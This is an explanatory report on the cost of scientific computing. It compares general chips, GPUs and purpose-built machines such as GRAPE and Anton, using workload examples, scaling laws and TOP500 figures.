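# Specialised hardware, general hardware progress and better algorithms in scientific computing, and when learned models become cheaper than conventional solvers

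## The workloads, the kinds of hardware and how gains are measured

Scientific computing is the use of computers to work out how physical systems behave, such as how a storm will move, how a protein changes shape or how tightly a molecule holds its electrons. The usual tool is a conventional solver, a program that uses numerical methods to approximately solve the equations governing the system. The largest solvers run on thousands of chips at once, and the amount of computation they need limits how fine a grid or how long a simulation a research group can run.

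That cost can fall in several ways. Ordinary chips improve, and scientists adopt chips that manufacturers developed for video games or artificial intelligence. A few groups build computers for a single calculation. Mathematicians find methods that reach the same answer with fewer operations. More recently, researchers have begun to train models, usually neural networks, to replace all or part of a solver. These learned models are also called "surrogates" or "emulators". These approaches are hard to compare, partly because a "tenfold speedup" may refer to a chip, to one part of a program or to the whole calculation.

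### Three workloads

Molecular dynamics simulates how atoms move. The program gives every atom a position and a velocity, computes the forces between atoms, moves each atom a tiny distance, and repeats. Each step typically covers about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), while some biological processes take milliseconds (Doijade, Alekseenko and colleagues, 2025, *Redesigning GROMACS Halo Exchange*). Simulating a millisecond therefore takes about 10¹² steps, and because each step starts from the positions produced by the last, the steps cannot run in parallel, however many processors are used. GROMACS, one of the most widely used packages, needs 100 to 200 microseconds per step at its fastest on several chips. At 100 microseconds per step, simulating a millisecond takes a little over three years.

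Weather and climate models, like most fluid simulations, divide space into cells and repeatedly update each cell from its neighbours. In *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution*, Klocke, Frauen and colleagues (2025) simulated the whole planet with cells 1.25 km across, using 336 million columns of air, each 90 levels deep. Halving the width of the cells quadruples the number of columns and also requires a shorter time step (in this model, 75 seconds at 10 km and 10 seconds at 1.25 km), so the work grows roughly as the cube of the resolution. Each cell needs little arithmetic for the amount of data involved, so the chip spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. Programmers call such code memory-bound.

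Quantum chemistry computes how electrons are arranged in a molecule. Two common methods are density functional theory and coupled cluster, and their main computational work is multiplying extremely large matrices, according to *Engineering Supercomputing Platforms for Biomolecular Applications* (2025). Coupled cluster stores its quantities in arrays with four indices. Le, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting floating point emulation in tensor contractions in relativistic coupled cluster theory*, reorder those arrays into ordinary matrices, multiply them, and reorder the result. In the standard version of coupled cluster, the number of operations grows as the square of the number of occupied orbitals (the states that electrons fill) times the fourth power of the number of empty ones, so doubling both numbers increases the work 64-fold.

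### Three kinds of hardware

A general-purpose processor, such as a CPU, runs any program reasonably well. An off-the-shelf accelerator is a commercially available chip that does some kinds of calculation much faster than a CPU. The main example is the GPU (graphics processing unit). A special-purpose machine is a computer whose chips are designed for one scientific computation, such as the Anton family of machines for molecular dynamics.

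CPUs and GPUs differ mostly in the trade-offs their designers made. Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, compare a CPU and a GPU of the time. The CPU did 28 calculations in parallel at around 3 GHz. The GPU did 3,584 at 1.1 GHz and had almost ten times the memory bandwidth, but it took at least six times as many clock cycles to fetch data from its nearest memory. The GPU is faster when there is a lot of identical, predictable work and slower otherwise.

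Authors disagree about whether GPUs count as specialised hardware, and readers who miss this can draw the wrong conclusion. Thompson and Spanuth call the GPU the most common type of specialised processor. Hennessy and Patterson (2019), in *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture*, also class it as a "domain-specific architecture", a category they keep separate from single-function chips. People who build molecular dynamics machines tend to treat GPUs as general hardware. *Fully Integrated On-FPGA Molecular Dynamics Simulations* (2019) contrasts Anton's custom chips with "commodity clusters", which places GPUs in the general category.

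Thompson and Spanuth found that the share of new supercomputers with specialised processors rose by about three percentage points a year. This is a shift towards specialised hardware on their definition, but on the other definition it is a shift towards mass-market hardware, and almost nobody builds specialised machines. A GPU resembles Anton in having traded breadth for speed, but it resembles a CPU in that buyers outside science paid for most of its development, and the second resemblance matters more for questions of cost. This report therefore uses three categories instead of two.

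Specialisation does not pay for every calculation. Thompson and Spanuth, drawing on Hennessy and Patterson's textbook, name four properties that favour it:

- parallelism: many calculations can run at once;
- regularity: the same operations arrive in a stable, predictable pattern;
- locality: the calculation needs few trips to memory;
- tolerance of low precision: fewer digits will do.

Matrix multiplication in quantum chemistry is highly parallel and regular and has good locality, and the debate is over how much numerical precision it needs. Grid-based weather codes are parallel and fairly regular but have poor locality. Molecular dynamics does a lot of arithmetic relative to its data and has long worked with mostly 32-bit numbers, but it can be parallelised only within each time step.

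### Number formats

Computers store a non-integer number as a sign, an exponent that sets the range and a mantissa that holds the digits. FP64, the 64-bit format, is accurate to about 16 decimal digits and is the standard in scientific codes. AI needs far fewer digits, and chip designers have catered to the AI market. The spacings in this table come from *Mixed-precision numerics in scientific applications* (Kashi, Lu and colleagues, 2024), and the speeds, for three recent NVIDIA GPUs, come from Le and colleagues.

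| Format | Bits | Gap between 1 and the next number | B200, peak (trillion operations/s) | B300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 64 | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 37 | 1.2 | 33 |
| FP32 | 32 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 75 | 75 | 130 |
| BF16 | 16 | 0.0078 | 2,250 | 2,250 | 4,000 |
| FP8 | 8 | 0.125 or 0.25 | 4,500 | 4,500 | 17,500 |

So a B200 does about 60 times as many operations per second in BF16 as in FP64. Price-performance, meaning calculations per second per unit of money, has no meaning until someone states the kind of calculation: between the B200 and the B300 the FP64 figure fell thirtyfold while the BF16 figure stayed put. (FP64 emulation, which pieces together accurate results from many low-precision operations, blurs the picture further.)

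Low precision, which from here on means 16 bits or fewer, can fail because a format has too little range as well as too few digits. FP16, the other common 16-bit format, cannot hold a number above 65,504. Kashi and colleagues describe experiments by Saffin and colleagues on the simplified physics in a weather model. With ten mantissa bits, the same number as FP16, forecasts stayed statistically close to the FP64 ones. However, the code crashed with FP16's five exponent bits, though it ran with eight.

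### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

Two trends improved ordinary chips for decades. Gordon Moore predicted in 1965 that the number of transistors on a given area of chip would double every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. People now call the second version Moore's law, though they often use the name loosely for any general improvement in chips. Robert Dennard observed that each transistor used less power as it shrank, so a square millimetre of silicon drew about the same power however many transistors it held. Manufacturers could therefore add transistors without overheating the chip.

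Hennessy and Patterson estimate that Moore's law began to slip around 2000 and that by 2018 chips were roughly a factor of 15 behind its projection. Dennard scaling slowed markedly from 2007 and had almost ended by 2012. Its end changed programmers' work more than the slowdown in Moore's law did, because software that could not use parallel hardware largely stopped getting faster on new chips. Chips still gained transistors, but running them all faster produced too much heat, so designers used them to add parallel processing units. Yearly gains on ordinary programs dropped from around 50 per cent to a few per cent.

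### Cost per result

The quantity that matters to a scientist is the cost of one finished result, such as a ten-day forecast or the energy of one molecule. It splits into three terms:

$$\text{cost per result} = \frac{\text{operations needed} \times \text{price per operation at peak}}{\text{fraction of peak achieved}}$$

Suppose a calculation needs 10¹⁸ operations, and a chip with a peak speed of 10¹³ operations per second rents for 3.60 dollars an hour. If the chip runs at peak speed throughout, with no idle time, each operation costs 10⁻¹⁶ dollars and the whole calculation costs 100 dollars. The calculation costs 200 dollars if the code reaches 50 per cent of peak, and 2,000 dollars if it reaches 5 per cent.

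General progress in chips lowers the price per operation. Accelerators lower it much further for the number formats they handle best, but many codes then reach a smaller fraction of peak speed. A special-purpose machine is meant to improve both the price and the fraction, since its designers can fit the memory and wiring to one calculation, but it has a large fixed cost. Better algorithms cut the number of operations. Sometimes they also lower the fraction, because a sophisticated method may access memory irregularly where a simple one reads it in order, and then the saving in money is smaller than the saving in arithmetic. A learned model changes all three terms. It replaces the solver's operations with a different and usually much smaller set, mostly low-precision matrix multiplications, which accelerators do cheaply and at a good fraction of peak. It also adds the cost of training data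 and training, which the formula leaves out.

The fraction of a machine's peak speed that a program reaches is easy to overlook, and it can differ a hundredfold between workloads. LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer, leads the TOP500 ranking. It reached 2.198 × 10¹⁸ operations per second on the ranking's main test, which solves a dense system of equations. That is about 80 per cent of its theoretical peak, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). On a companion test with sparse matrices, which is much closer to what a fluid code does, TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) lists it at 22 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. That is 0.8 per cent of the same peak, yet it is the highest score on that test. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports that both scores were unchanged in the November list. A useful operation on the same machine can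 therefore cost about a hundred times as much for one kind of science as for another. Real quantum chemistry is closer to the dense test. Kashi and colleagues cite a density functional code that ran at 43.1 per cent of FP64 peak on Frontier, an American supercomputer.

One objection is that the formula measures the wrong quantity. Dongarra, Reed and Gannon argue in *Ride the Wave, Build the Future* that energy and data movement are now the scarce resources, and that moving a number takes more energy than doing arithmetic with it. They would rather measure joules per solution. The three-term version of the formula still accounts for time lost to data movement, which appears as a low fraction of peak performance, but it does not explain why the fraction is low.

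### Amdahl's law and the roofline

Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, covers the case where only part of a program gets faster. Let f be that part's runtime share, its fraction of the total running time, and let s be the factor by which it speeds up. The whole program then speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

If part of a program takes 80 per cent of the running time and a new chip runs that part ten times faster, the whole program runs 1/(0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6, times faster. Even if that part took no time, the program would run only five times faster.

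Measured cases follow the formula closely. *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* (2026) reports a weather calculation in which matrix multiplication took half the running time. A faster method sped up the multiplications 2.4 times and the whole calculation 1.4 times. Multiplication then took 31 per cent of the time, so a second improvement of the same size would speed up the whole calculation only about 1.2 times. In *Integrating a Python Dynamical core into ICON* (2026), a rewrite improved the fluid-flow part of a weather model by 20 to 30 per cent and the full model by 10 to 15 per cent, again because that part took half the time. A learned model that replaces one component of a solver is subject to the same limit, however fast it is.

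The roofline, a model by Williams, Waterman and Patterson, in *Roofline*, deals with memory. A chip can go no faster than its arithmetic units allow, and no faster than memory can feed them, so

$$\text{attainable speed} = \min(\text{peak arithmetic},\ \text{bandwidth} \times \text{operations per byte})$$

where operations per byte is the arithmetic a program does for each byte it moves to or from main memory. Imagine a chip with a peak of 10 trillion operations per second and a bandwidth of 2 trillion bytes per second. A code that does half an operation per byte gets 1 trillion operations per second, a tenth of peak. Double the arithmetic units and it still gets 1 trillion, which is now a twentieth. Only a code with at least 5 operations per byte can reach the original peak.

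Williams and colleagues put a typical grid update at 0.33 to 0.50 operations per byte, and multiplication of a sparse matrix by a vector at 0.17 to 0.25. Multiplying two dense n-by-n matrices takes about 2n³ operations on 3n² numbers. If each number takes 8 bytes and moves to or from memory only once, the ratio is n/12 operations per byte, or 100 for matrices with only 1,200 rows. This higher ratio allows dense matrix multiplication to approach the hardware's peak speed, which grid codes can't do.

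The roofline also limits the gain from low precision. A memory-bound code that switches from FP64 to FP32 halves the bytes it moves, so it gains at most a factor of 2, as Kashi and colleagues point out, whatever the chip's FP32 peak. The roofline also makes the table above less discouraging. Rubin's FP64 peak is slightly lower than the B200's, but Dongarra and colleagues list its memory bandwidth as 22 terabytes per second, compared with 8 for the B200. A memory-bound FP64 code could therefore run up to 2.75 times faster on Rubin.

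### A bigger problem, or the same problem sooner

Extra chips can be used to solve a larger problem while each processor keeps the same amount of work (weak scaling), or to solve the same problem sooner (strong scaling). Gustafson (1988) made the case for weak scaling in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*. On 1,024 processors, his group at Sandia National Laboratories obtained speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 on programs whose serial part was 0.4 to 0.8 per cent. Amdahl's formula, which assumes a fixed problem size, would allow at most 125 to 250. The group exceeded that limit because it enlarged the problems with the machine, and the serial part did not grow with them.

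His view that users always enlarge the problem fits weather forecasting better than biology. *A Domain Specific Language for Performance Portable Molecular Dynamics Algorithms* (2017) reports parallel efficiency above 90 per cent with 512,000 particles per processor core, which is excellent weak scaling. But a biologist studying one protein of 100,000 atoms has no use for a simulation of billions of particles. Doijade and colleagues say strong scaling is necessary in this field.

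Even weather models slow down when their grids get finer and the number of chips grows in proportion. Klocke and colleagues kept about 90 per cent efficiency while enlarging the problem 64-fold, but they held the time step at 10 seconds throughout, and *Integrating a Python Dynamical core into ICON* calls this kind of test unrealistic. A real 10 km model takes 75-second steps, so a 1.25 km model with 64 times the chips still advances through simulated time at least 7.5 times more slowly than the 10 km model.

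Strong scaling makes a simulation more expensive. When Klocke and colleagues went from 2,048 chips to 20,480, their model sped up from 32.7 simulated days per day to 145.7, about 4.5 times faster on ten times the hardware. Each simulated day therefore used more than twice as much chip time. Efficiency falls because communication takes a growing share of the time as each chip's portion of the grid shrinks. *SD3* (2026) reports the same limit for a global weather model with a 1.5 km grid. *Disruptive Changes in Field Equation Modeling* (2022) says that strong scaling breaks down at 10,000 to 15,000 cells per core for most fluid codes.

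In molecular dynamics the minimum time per step is lower still, and faster arithmetic does not reduce it. Starting one task on a GPU typically takes 2 to 10 microseconds, and a GROMACS step involves about 20 such starts. Programmers can overlap much of this delay with other work, but when a whole step takes only 100 microseconds, little other work remains. A laboratory with more GPUs can easily run a hundred separate simulations of its protein, but making one simulation cover a hundred times as much simulated time is much harder.

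## The case for waiting for general hardware progress

The simplest way to lower the cost per result is to run the same program on newer chips as they come out, either CPUs or, for a group whose code already runs on GPUs, the next GPU. The group doesn't have to design a chip, and it can keep using its code, which may contain decades of work by people who have since retired. Other buyers pay for nearly all of the chips' development. Sales data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI and computing hardware, add up to about 60 billion dollars spent on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025.

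General chips also used to overtake special designs within a few years. US statistics show processors improving by 48 per cent a year in 2000–04. Suppose a team then planned a machine ten times as fast as a general one of the same price, and needed four years to build it. By the time it ran, general chips would have improved 4.8-fold. The remaining twofold lead would have disappeared in about two more years.

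That argument has since become much weaker, because the improvement slowed to 29 per cent a year in 2004–08 and 8 per cent in 2008–13. At 8 per cent, the same machine would start with a sevenfold lead and keep some of it for 26 years, though whether that would repay its development cost has to be calculated separately.

### When to delay a calculation

Taken literally, waiting means postponing the calculation itself. Suppose it would take T years on the machine that a group can afford today, and that the speed the same money buys grows by a fraction g each year. Write r for ln(1 + g). If the group waits w years, buys a machine and runs the whole calculation on it, the result arrives after

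$$w + T e^{-rw}$$

years. The best delay is ln(rT)/r, which is positive only when T is greater than 1/r. At 48 per cent a year, 1/r is about two and a half years, and at 8 per cent it is 13. Few groups run a single calculation for that long. A group that wants its answer soon should therefore nearly always start now, and it can still move to a faster machine partway through.

A group short of money has more reason to wait. If the speed a dollar buys grows by 49 per cent a year, a grant spent two years later buys 2.2 times as much computation, however long each run takes. The case for waiting therefore depends heavily on the growth rate, and published rates differ widely because some measure the speed of one chip, some the speed a dollar buys, and others all the computing power sold.

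### Speed per chip

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) compared the specifications of 47 AI chips from 2010 to 2023. Peak FP32 speed doubled every 2.3 years, but memory bandwidth doubled only about every 4 years. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* finds the same doubling time for 16-bit arithmetic, equivalent to growth of 36 per cent a year.

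Over ten years, those rates multiply arithmetic speed by 20 and bandwidth by less than 6. A program that needs 5 operations per byte to reach a chip's peak speed at the start of the decade needs about 18 at the end. A memory-bound code stays memory-bound and speeds up only as much as bandwidth does, so the fraction of peak speed it reaches falls by almost three quarters. Molecular dynamics at its minimum time per step may gain even less.

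Some of the progress since 2010 came from a change that programmers can make only once. Epoch AI estimates that moving from FP32 to 16-bit arithmetic on matrix units, the parts of a chip built for matrix multiplication, gave a further factor of roughly 10. Codes that need more than 16-bit precision did not benefit. When Epoch AI announced its hardware database, it put growth in raw operations per second at only about 20 per cent a year, with further gains from matrix units and smaller formats. That figure is hard to reconcile with the 2023 study, whose FP32 trend also excludes matrix units, so the underlying rate is less certain than a single doubling time suggests.

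### Speed per dollar

Faster chips have also become more expensive. NVIDIA's GB300 is about 200 times as fast as its 2016 P100 but costs about 5.5 times as much, so Epoch AI estimates that a dollar buys 37 times the speed. In an earlier study of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, Epoch AI found that FP32 speed per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years. That is far slower than "Huang's law", a claim by NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that GPUs improve 25-fold every five years.

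The recent rate is higher. For each quarter since the start of 2023, Epoch AI divided the combined peak performance of the AI chips sold by inflation-adjusted spending on them. This ratio grew by about 49 per cent a year up to the end of 2025 (90 per cent confidence interval of 36 to 66 per cent), doubling every 1.7 years. Growth was only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly 100 per cent a year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. A laboratory that put off a purchase in early 2023 would have got very little extra performance for its money by mid-2024, but much more by late 2025.

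Most scientific codes will gain less than 49 per cent. Epoch AI counts "bit-operations", meaning operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the format, so its measure fully counts low-precision arithmetic that a solver may be unable to use. On this measure, a GB300 provides about a third more performance per dollar than a GB200, although its FP64 speed is about a thirtieth of the GB200's. The prices also exclude the rest of the server. For the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, Epoch AI uses what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, which is probably less than an outside buyer would pay.

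### Total computing power sold

In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, after roughly sixfold growth in 2023. This is the fastest published rate, but it is the least useful to a laboratory because much of the growth comes from buyers spending more.

Epoch AI's price data indicate that the computing power sold in the chips it covers rose about 40-fold between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025. Spending on those chips rose about 16-fold, from 3.8 billion dollars to 60 billion, while performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold. A laboratory with a constant budget could therefore buy 2.5 times as much computing power at the end of the period as at the start.

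Supercomputers built for science have benefited little from this boom. The newest TOP500 list, published in November 2026, has the same top ten as the June list and only 27 new systems, which TOP500 (2026) calls the lowest number ever recorded "by a wide margin". *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site Guancha, reports that the combined speed of all 500 machines rose by 4.4 per cent in six months, to 19.57 exaflops (an exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations per second). It also reports that the organisers think new hardware is going into AI clusters instead.

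Morgan (2026), in *AMD And Nvidia Are Neck And Neck In HPC Supercomputing*, observes that supercomputing has fallen behind the pace of doubling every two years and blames budgets much more than technology. If budgets are the main cause, slow growth in the TOP500's total performance is poor evidence that chips have stopped improving. Nor does fast growth in AI chip sales provide good evidence of rapid improvement.

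### What LineShine shows about price and energy

LineShine, which took first place in June 2026, seems at first to support the case for general hardware. It uses only CPUs, while the four other machines above one exaflop in FP64 all use accelerators. It should also be simpler to program, because programmers don't have to decide which work to send to separate GPUs and then move the data there and back. Xinhua's *China's LineShine tops supercomputer ranking with all-CPU architecture* (2026) lists the drawbacks of separate GPUs as data-transfer overhead, complex programming and underused hardware.

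But a laboratory could not have obtained LineShine's processor, the LX2, by waiting for the mass market. The LX2 has 304 cores, matrix units for AI, and 32 gigabytes of fast memory in the same package. Cozma (2026), in *TOP500 at ISC’26*, gives its quoted FP64 speed as 60.3 trillion operations per second at 690 watts, well above the B200's 37 trillion. Morgan describes the chip as the work of the Shenzhen supercomputing centre and Huawei, and 翁 notes that American export controls had cut the centre off from American GPUs. LineShine therefore has the programming advantages of general hardware but not its main economic advantage, a mass market that has already paid for the design.

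There is also no good way to work out the cost of computing on LineShine. The TOP500 lists speed and power but no prices, and Tom's Hardware reports that even the factory that made the chips is unconfirmed.

Doing without GPUs carries a modest energy penalty for LineShine. It uses about 17 per cent more energy per operation than El Capitan, the American machine it displaced. According to TOP500, LineShine draws 42.2 megawatts and does 52 billion operations per joule on the list's main test, against 61 billion for El Capitan. At an assumed price of 10 US cents per kilowatt-hour, a year at full power costs about 37 million dollars, and matching El Capitan's efficiency would save about 5 million of that.

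Having GPUs doesn't guarantee efficiency either. Aurora, another American machine, has GPUs but performs only 26 billion operations per joule, based on the speed and power listed in TOP500 (2026). The disadvantage of using only CPUs grows when lower precision is enough. On a test that allows mixed precision, LineShine runs 3.6 times as fast as it does in FP64, while El Capitan runs 9.2 times as fast.

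### Why the main TOP500 test overstates gains for memory-bound codes

The TOP500 ranks machines by High-Performance Linpack (HPL), a test that solves a dense system of linear equations. Solving n equations takes about ⅔n³ operations on n² numbers, and operators choose a very large n, so memory bandwidth hardly limits the result.

The companion test, High-Performance Conjugate Gradient (HPCG), spends much of its time multiplying a sparse matrix by a vector. Each stored entry is used in only one multiplication and one addition. If an entry takes 8 bytes and its position in the matrix another 4, that is 2 operations for 12 bytes, or 0.17 per byte. Extra arithmetic units, which speed up HPL, therefore do very little for HPCG.

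Fugaku, a Japanese machine that also uses only CPUs, led the TOP500 in 2020, so comparing it with LineShine gives a rough idea of how much such machines improved in six years. The speed and power figures in this table come from the TOP500 list and its HPCG page. The processor counts are each machine's total cores divided by its cores per processor.

| | Fugaku | LineShine | LineShine ÷ Fugaku |
|---|---|---|---|
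| Processors | 158,976 | 45,360 | 0.29 |
| HPL, whole machine (10¹⁵ operations/s) | 442 | 2,198 | 5.0 |
| HPCG, whole machine (10¹⁵ operations/s) | 16.0 | 22.0 | 1.4 |
| HPL per processor (10¹² operations/s) | 2.8 | 48.5 | 17 |
| HPCG per processor (10¹² operations/s) | 0.10 | 0.49 | 4.8 |
| HPL per joule (10⁹ operations) | 14.8 | 52.1 | 3.5 |
| HPCG per joule (10⁹ operations) | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.97 |

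Over six years, the results in the table range from a 17-fold improvement to a slight decline. The gains per processor are the largest, partly because an LX2 is a much bigger chip that draws far more power. On HPL, performance per joule rose at a rate of one doubling every 3.3 years. Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* gives a doubling every two years for 16-bit arithmetic on the leading AI chips. On HPCG, performance per joule did not improve. The HPCG figure per joule is approximate because it uses the power listed with each machine's HPL result, and a processor may draw less power while waiting for memory.

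Fugaku is also unusually hard to beat on HPCG, because its processors have a lot of memory bandwidth relative to their arithmetic speed. Its HPCG speed is 3.6 per cent of its HPL speed, compared with about 1 per cent for LineShine, El Capitan and Frontier. Progress over the past six years would look faster if the comparison started from a different machine. The comparison can't give a general rate of progress, but it shows how far a ranking by HPL can mislead someone who runs a fluid code.

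HPCG has weaknesses too. Only a little over a quarter of TOP500 systems had submitted a score as of November 2025, according to HPCG (2025), and memory bandwidth limits the benchmark more than it limits many real programs. A typical grid update, for example, does two or three times as many operations per byte as the sparse multiplication above. But the grid update is still memory-bound on a B200, which needs about 4.6 operations per byte to reach its FP64 peak, at least nine times what the update does. If bandwidth keeps doubling every four years, a weather-modelling group that relies on new chips alone can expect its code to speed up by about 19 per cent a year per chip, roughly half the rate for arithmetic.

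## The case for machines built for one scientific computation

A research group can design a chip for its own calculation, accepting a large fixed cost in the hope of a speed that general chips won't reach for many years. Two families of such machines have lasted several generations. GRAPE was built to compute the motion of stars, and Anton was built to simulate molecules. GPUs took over most of GRAPE's work within a few years of becoming programmable, but Anton is still roughly a hundred times faster than GPUs at running a single protein simulation. The outcomes differ because GRAPE's advantage was mainly in arithmetic, which GPUs also do well, while much of Anton's comes from how quickly its chips exchange data.

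### GRAPE and MDGRAPE

To simulate a cluster of N stars, a program has to compute the gravitational pull between every pair, which takes about N²/2 calculations, and then move N stars. With 100,000 stars there are five billion pairs, so nearly all the running time goes on one short formula. In 1989 astronomers at the University of Tokyo began building a family of machines called GRAPE, short for "gravity pipe", with that formula wired into the hardware. An ordinary host computer sent the stars' positions to the GRAPE boards, received the total force on each star and did the remaining calculations.

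The "pipe" is a pipeline, a row of arithmetic units that each do one operation and pass the result to the next. One unit subtracts two positions, the next squares the difference, and so on until the last adds the force to a running total. A new pair can enter every clock cycle, and the hardware doesn't have to fetch instructions. GRAPE-6, completed in 2002, had 2,048 chips with six pipelines each, running at only 90 MHz. Its designers counted 57 operations per pair, which gives a peak of 63 trillion operations per second. The Earth Simulator, the fastest general-purpose supercomputer of the time, had a peak of about 40 trillion.

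MDGRAPE adapted the idea to molecules. Its pipelines looked up the force in a table instead of applying the law of gravity, so a user could load the force law for the molecules being simulated. In 2006 the Japanese research institute RIKEN finished MDGRAPE-3, which had a nominal peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second. It never appeared in the TOP500 because it couldn't run the list's test program.

Leaving everything else to the host adds little to the running time of a gravity code, because the pipelines' work grows as N² and the host's only as N. In molecular dynamics, an atom interacts directly only with its neighbours, so both kinds of work grow as N. The host's share of the running time therefore doesn't shrink as the simulation gets bigger, and Amdahl's law limits the speedup.

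GRAPE's simple division of labour also made it easy to replace. Its task suits a GPU because summing N² forces from N positions takes so much arithmetic per byte that memory bandwidth hardly matters, and every pair needs the same operations. NVIDIA released the CUDA programming tools in 2007. Within about two years, astronomers had written a library that accepted the same calls as a GRAPE-6 board and ran them on a GPU, so existing star-cluster codes could switch with few changes.

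Low prices also helped GPUs. Grimm and Stadel (2026), in *Terrestrial planet formation in the era of GPU computing*, recall that cheap gaming cards at first matched data-centre GPUs even in double-precision (FP64) arithmetic. In large simulations, their planet-formation code, GENGA, runs about 150 times as fast on a GPU as on one CPU core, and 20 times as fast as on 16 cores. With few bodies, a multicore CPU is at least ten times as fast as the GPU, partly because starting each task on the GPU takes time. Simulations of a protein in water have the same problem, because each step involves little computation.

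### What Anton has to do in each step

D. E. Shaw Research, a private laboratory in New York, built Anton. David Shaw, who founded and funds the laboratory, is a former computer science professor who made a fortune from a hedge fund. The laboratory wanted to run single simulations that covered a millisecond of simulated time and finished in months at most.

According to a Hot Chips conference talk by D. E. Shaw Research (2008), the best software on a fast cluster in 2003 took 10 milliseconds per time step. The company designed its Anton machine to take 15 microseconds, about 670 times less. The designers estimated that this was 100 times the improvement that five years of Moore's law would bring, so they had allowed for the risk that general-purpose chips would overtake their machine.

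A time step for a protein in water has several parts:

- forces between atoms that lie within a cutoff distance of about a nanometre, which the program computes pair by pair;
- long-range electrostatic forces, for which it spreads the atoms' charges onto a regular mesh, applies a Fourier transform and interpolates the forces back to the atoms;
- forces along chemical bonds;
- the new velocities and positions.

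GROMACS on one Intel Xeon core spent 71 per cent of its time on tasks that hard-wired pipelines could take over, mostly computing pair-by-pair forces. By Amdahl's law, speeding up only those tasks could make the simulation at most about 3.4 times faster (1/0.29). The designers therefore had to speed up every part of each simulation step, including those too irregular to hard-wire.

### Hard-wired pipelines and programmable cores

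Each Anton 1 chip has 32 pipelines that work much like MDGRAPE's. A pipeline can output the combined electrostatic and van der Waals force between two atoms every clock cycle, using tables that the user loads. Eight small circuits in front of each pipeline test candidate pairs with a crude 8-bit distance check, so the pipeline spends little time on atoms too far apart to matter.

The chip mostly uses fixed-point numbers, which are evenly spaced, instead of floating-point ones. *Millisecond-Scale Molecular Dynamics Simulations on Anton*, a 2009 paper on the finished machine by Shaw, Dror and colleagues, reports that a 32-bit fixed-point adder takes about a tenth of the area of a floating-point adder and a quarter of the time. Fixed-point sums are also the same whatever order the numbers are added in. The team repeated simulations of more than four billion steps and got bit-for-bit identical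 results, which most molecular dynamics programs can't do.

Eight programmable cores on the same chip do the Fourier transforms, most of the bond calculations and the movement of the atoms. They have special instructions for three-dimensional geometry but can run any program, though their software tools are weak and they need expert programmers. The 2008 talk gave speedups by task for a 512-chip machine over GROMACS. The pair forces ran 50,000 times faster, the bond forces 4,600 times, the Fourier transforms 3,700 times and the position updates 1,200 times. The whole step ran 9,000 times faster. Per chip, the speedup was 17.6 times for the whole step and 98 times for the pair forces.

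The designers also changed the numerical method to suit the hardware. A longer cutoff permits a coarser mesh, which moves work from the Fourier transform to the pair forces. Raising the cutoff from 9 to 13 ångströms (an ångström is a tenth of a nanometre) and halving the number of mesh points in each direction slowed a step on a Xeon core from 88.5 to 184.5 milliseconds, but sped up a step on Anton from 39.2 to 15.4 microseconds. Comparisons between such machines therefore depend heavily on the settings. Anton's 512 chips were 12,000 times as fast as the Xeon core when both used Anton's preferred settings, but only about 5,700 times as fast when each machine used the settings that suited it better.

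### The network

With arithmetic this fast, communication takes up much of each step. Each chip handles the atoms in one small box of the simulated water, and it needs the positions of atoms in nearby boxes before it can compute the forces on its own atoms. Anton's chips form a three-dimensional grid that matches the arrangement of the boxes, and each chip has direct links to six neighbours. A chip sends thousands of messages in a typical step, some with only four bytes of data. Ordinary cluster networks handle such messages inefficiently because each message has a fixed delay, however short it is.

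Shim, Greskamp and colleagues (2022), in *The Specialized High-Performance Network on Anton 3*, measured a delay of 55 nanoseconds between cores on neighbouring chips. InfiniBand, a common supercomputer network, typically takes about 1,000 nanoseconds, and the custom network in Fugaku takes at least 490. Anton 3 saves time partly by doing in hardware what other machines do in software. Each block of memory counts incoming messages and releases a waiting core as soon as the last one arrives. The network also halves traffic, mainly by sending only the change in each atom's position since the previous step.

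Anton 3 can finish a whole step in about a microsecond. On InfiniBand, one message would take that long.

### Three generations and their rivals

The usual benchmark is a protein called DHFR in water, a system of 23,558 atoms. In the table below, the hardware figures come from Shim and colleagues, and the speed for the second machine comes from *Anton 2* (Shaw, Grossman and colleagues, 2014). For Anton 3, *Breaking the mold* (Perez, Thompson and colleagues, 2024) lists 980,000 steps per second on 64 chips for a system of this size. That is about 212 microseconds of simulated time a day if each step covers 2.5 femtoseconds, as it did on Anton 1.

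| | Anton 1 | Anton 2 | Anton 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First powered on | 2008 | 2013 | 2020 |
| Manufacturing process | 90 nm | 40 nm | 7 nm |
| Pair interactions per chip (10⁹/s) | 31 | 251 | 5,914 |
| Bandwidth between chips (GB/s) | 76 | 336 | 696 |
| Chips in the benchmark run | 512 | 512 | 64 |
| Simulated time per day (µs) | 16.4 | 85 | about 212 |

Anton 1 completed a 1,031-microsecond simulation of a small protein. The longest comparable simulation before it covered 10 microseconds. Anton 1's designers describe it as about two orders of magnitude faster than general machines, but the factor depends on the comparison. Anton 1 was 35 times as fast as the fastest earlier run of the benchmark, which reached 0.471 microseconds a day on a 512-node cluster. That run used only two of the eight cores in each node, because using more cores or more nodes slowed it down. Few groups would leave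 so many cores idle, and in practice cluster simulations ran at about 0.1 microseconds a day, which makes the factor about 160.

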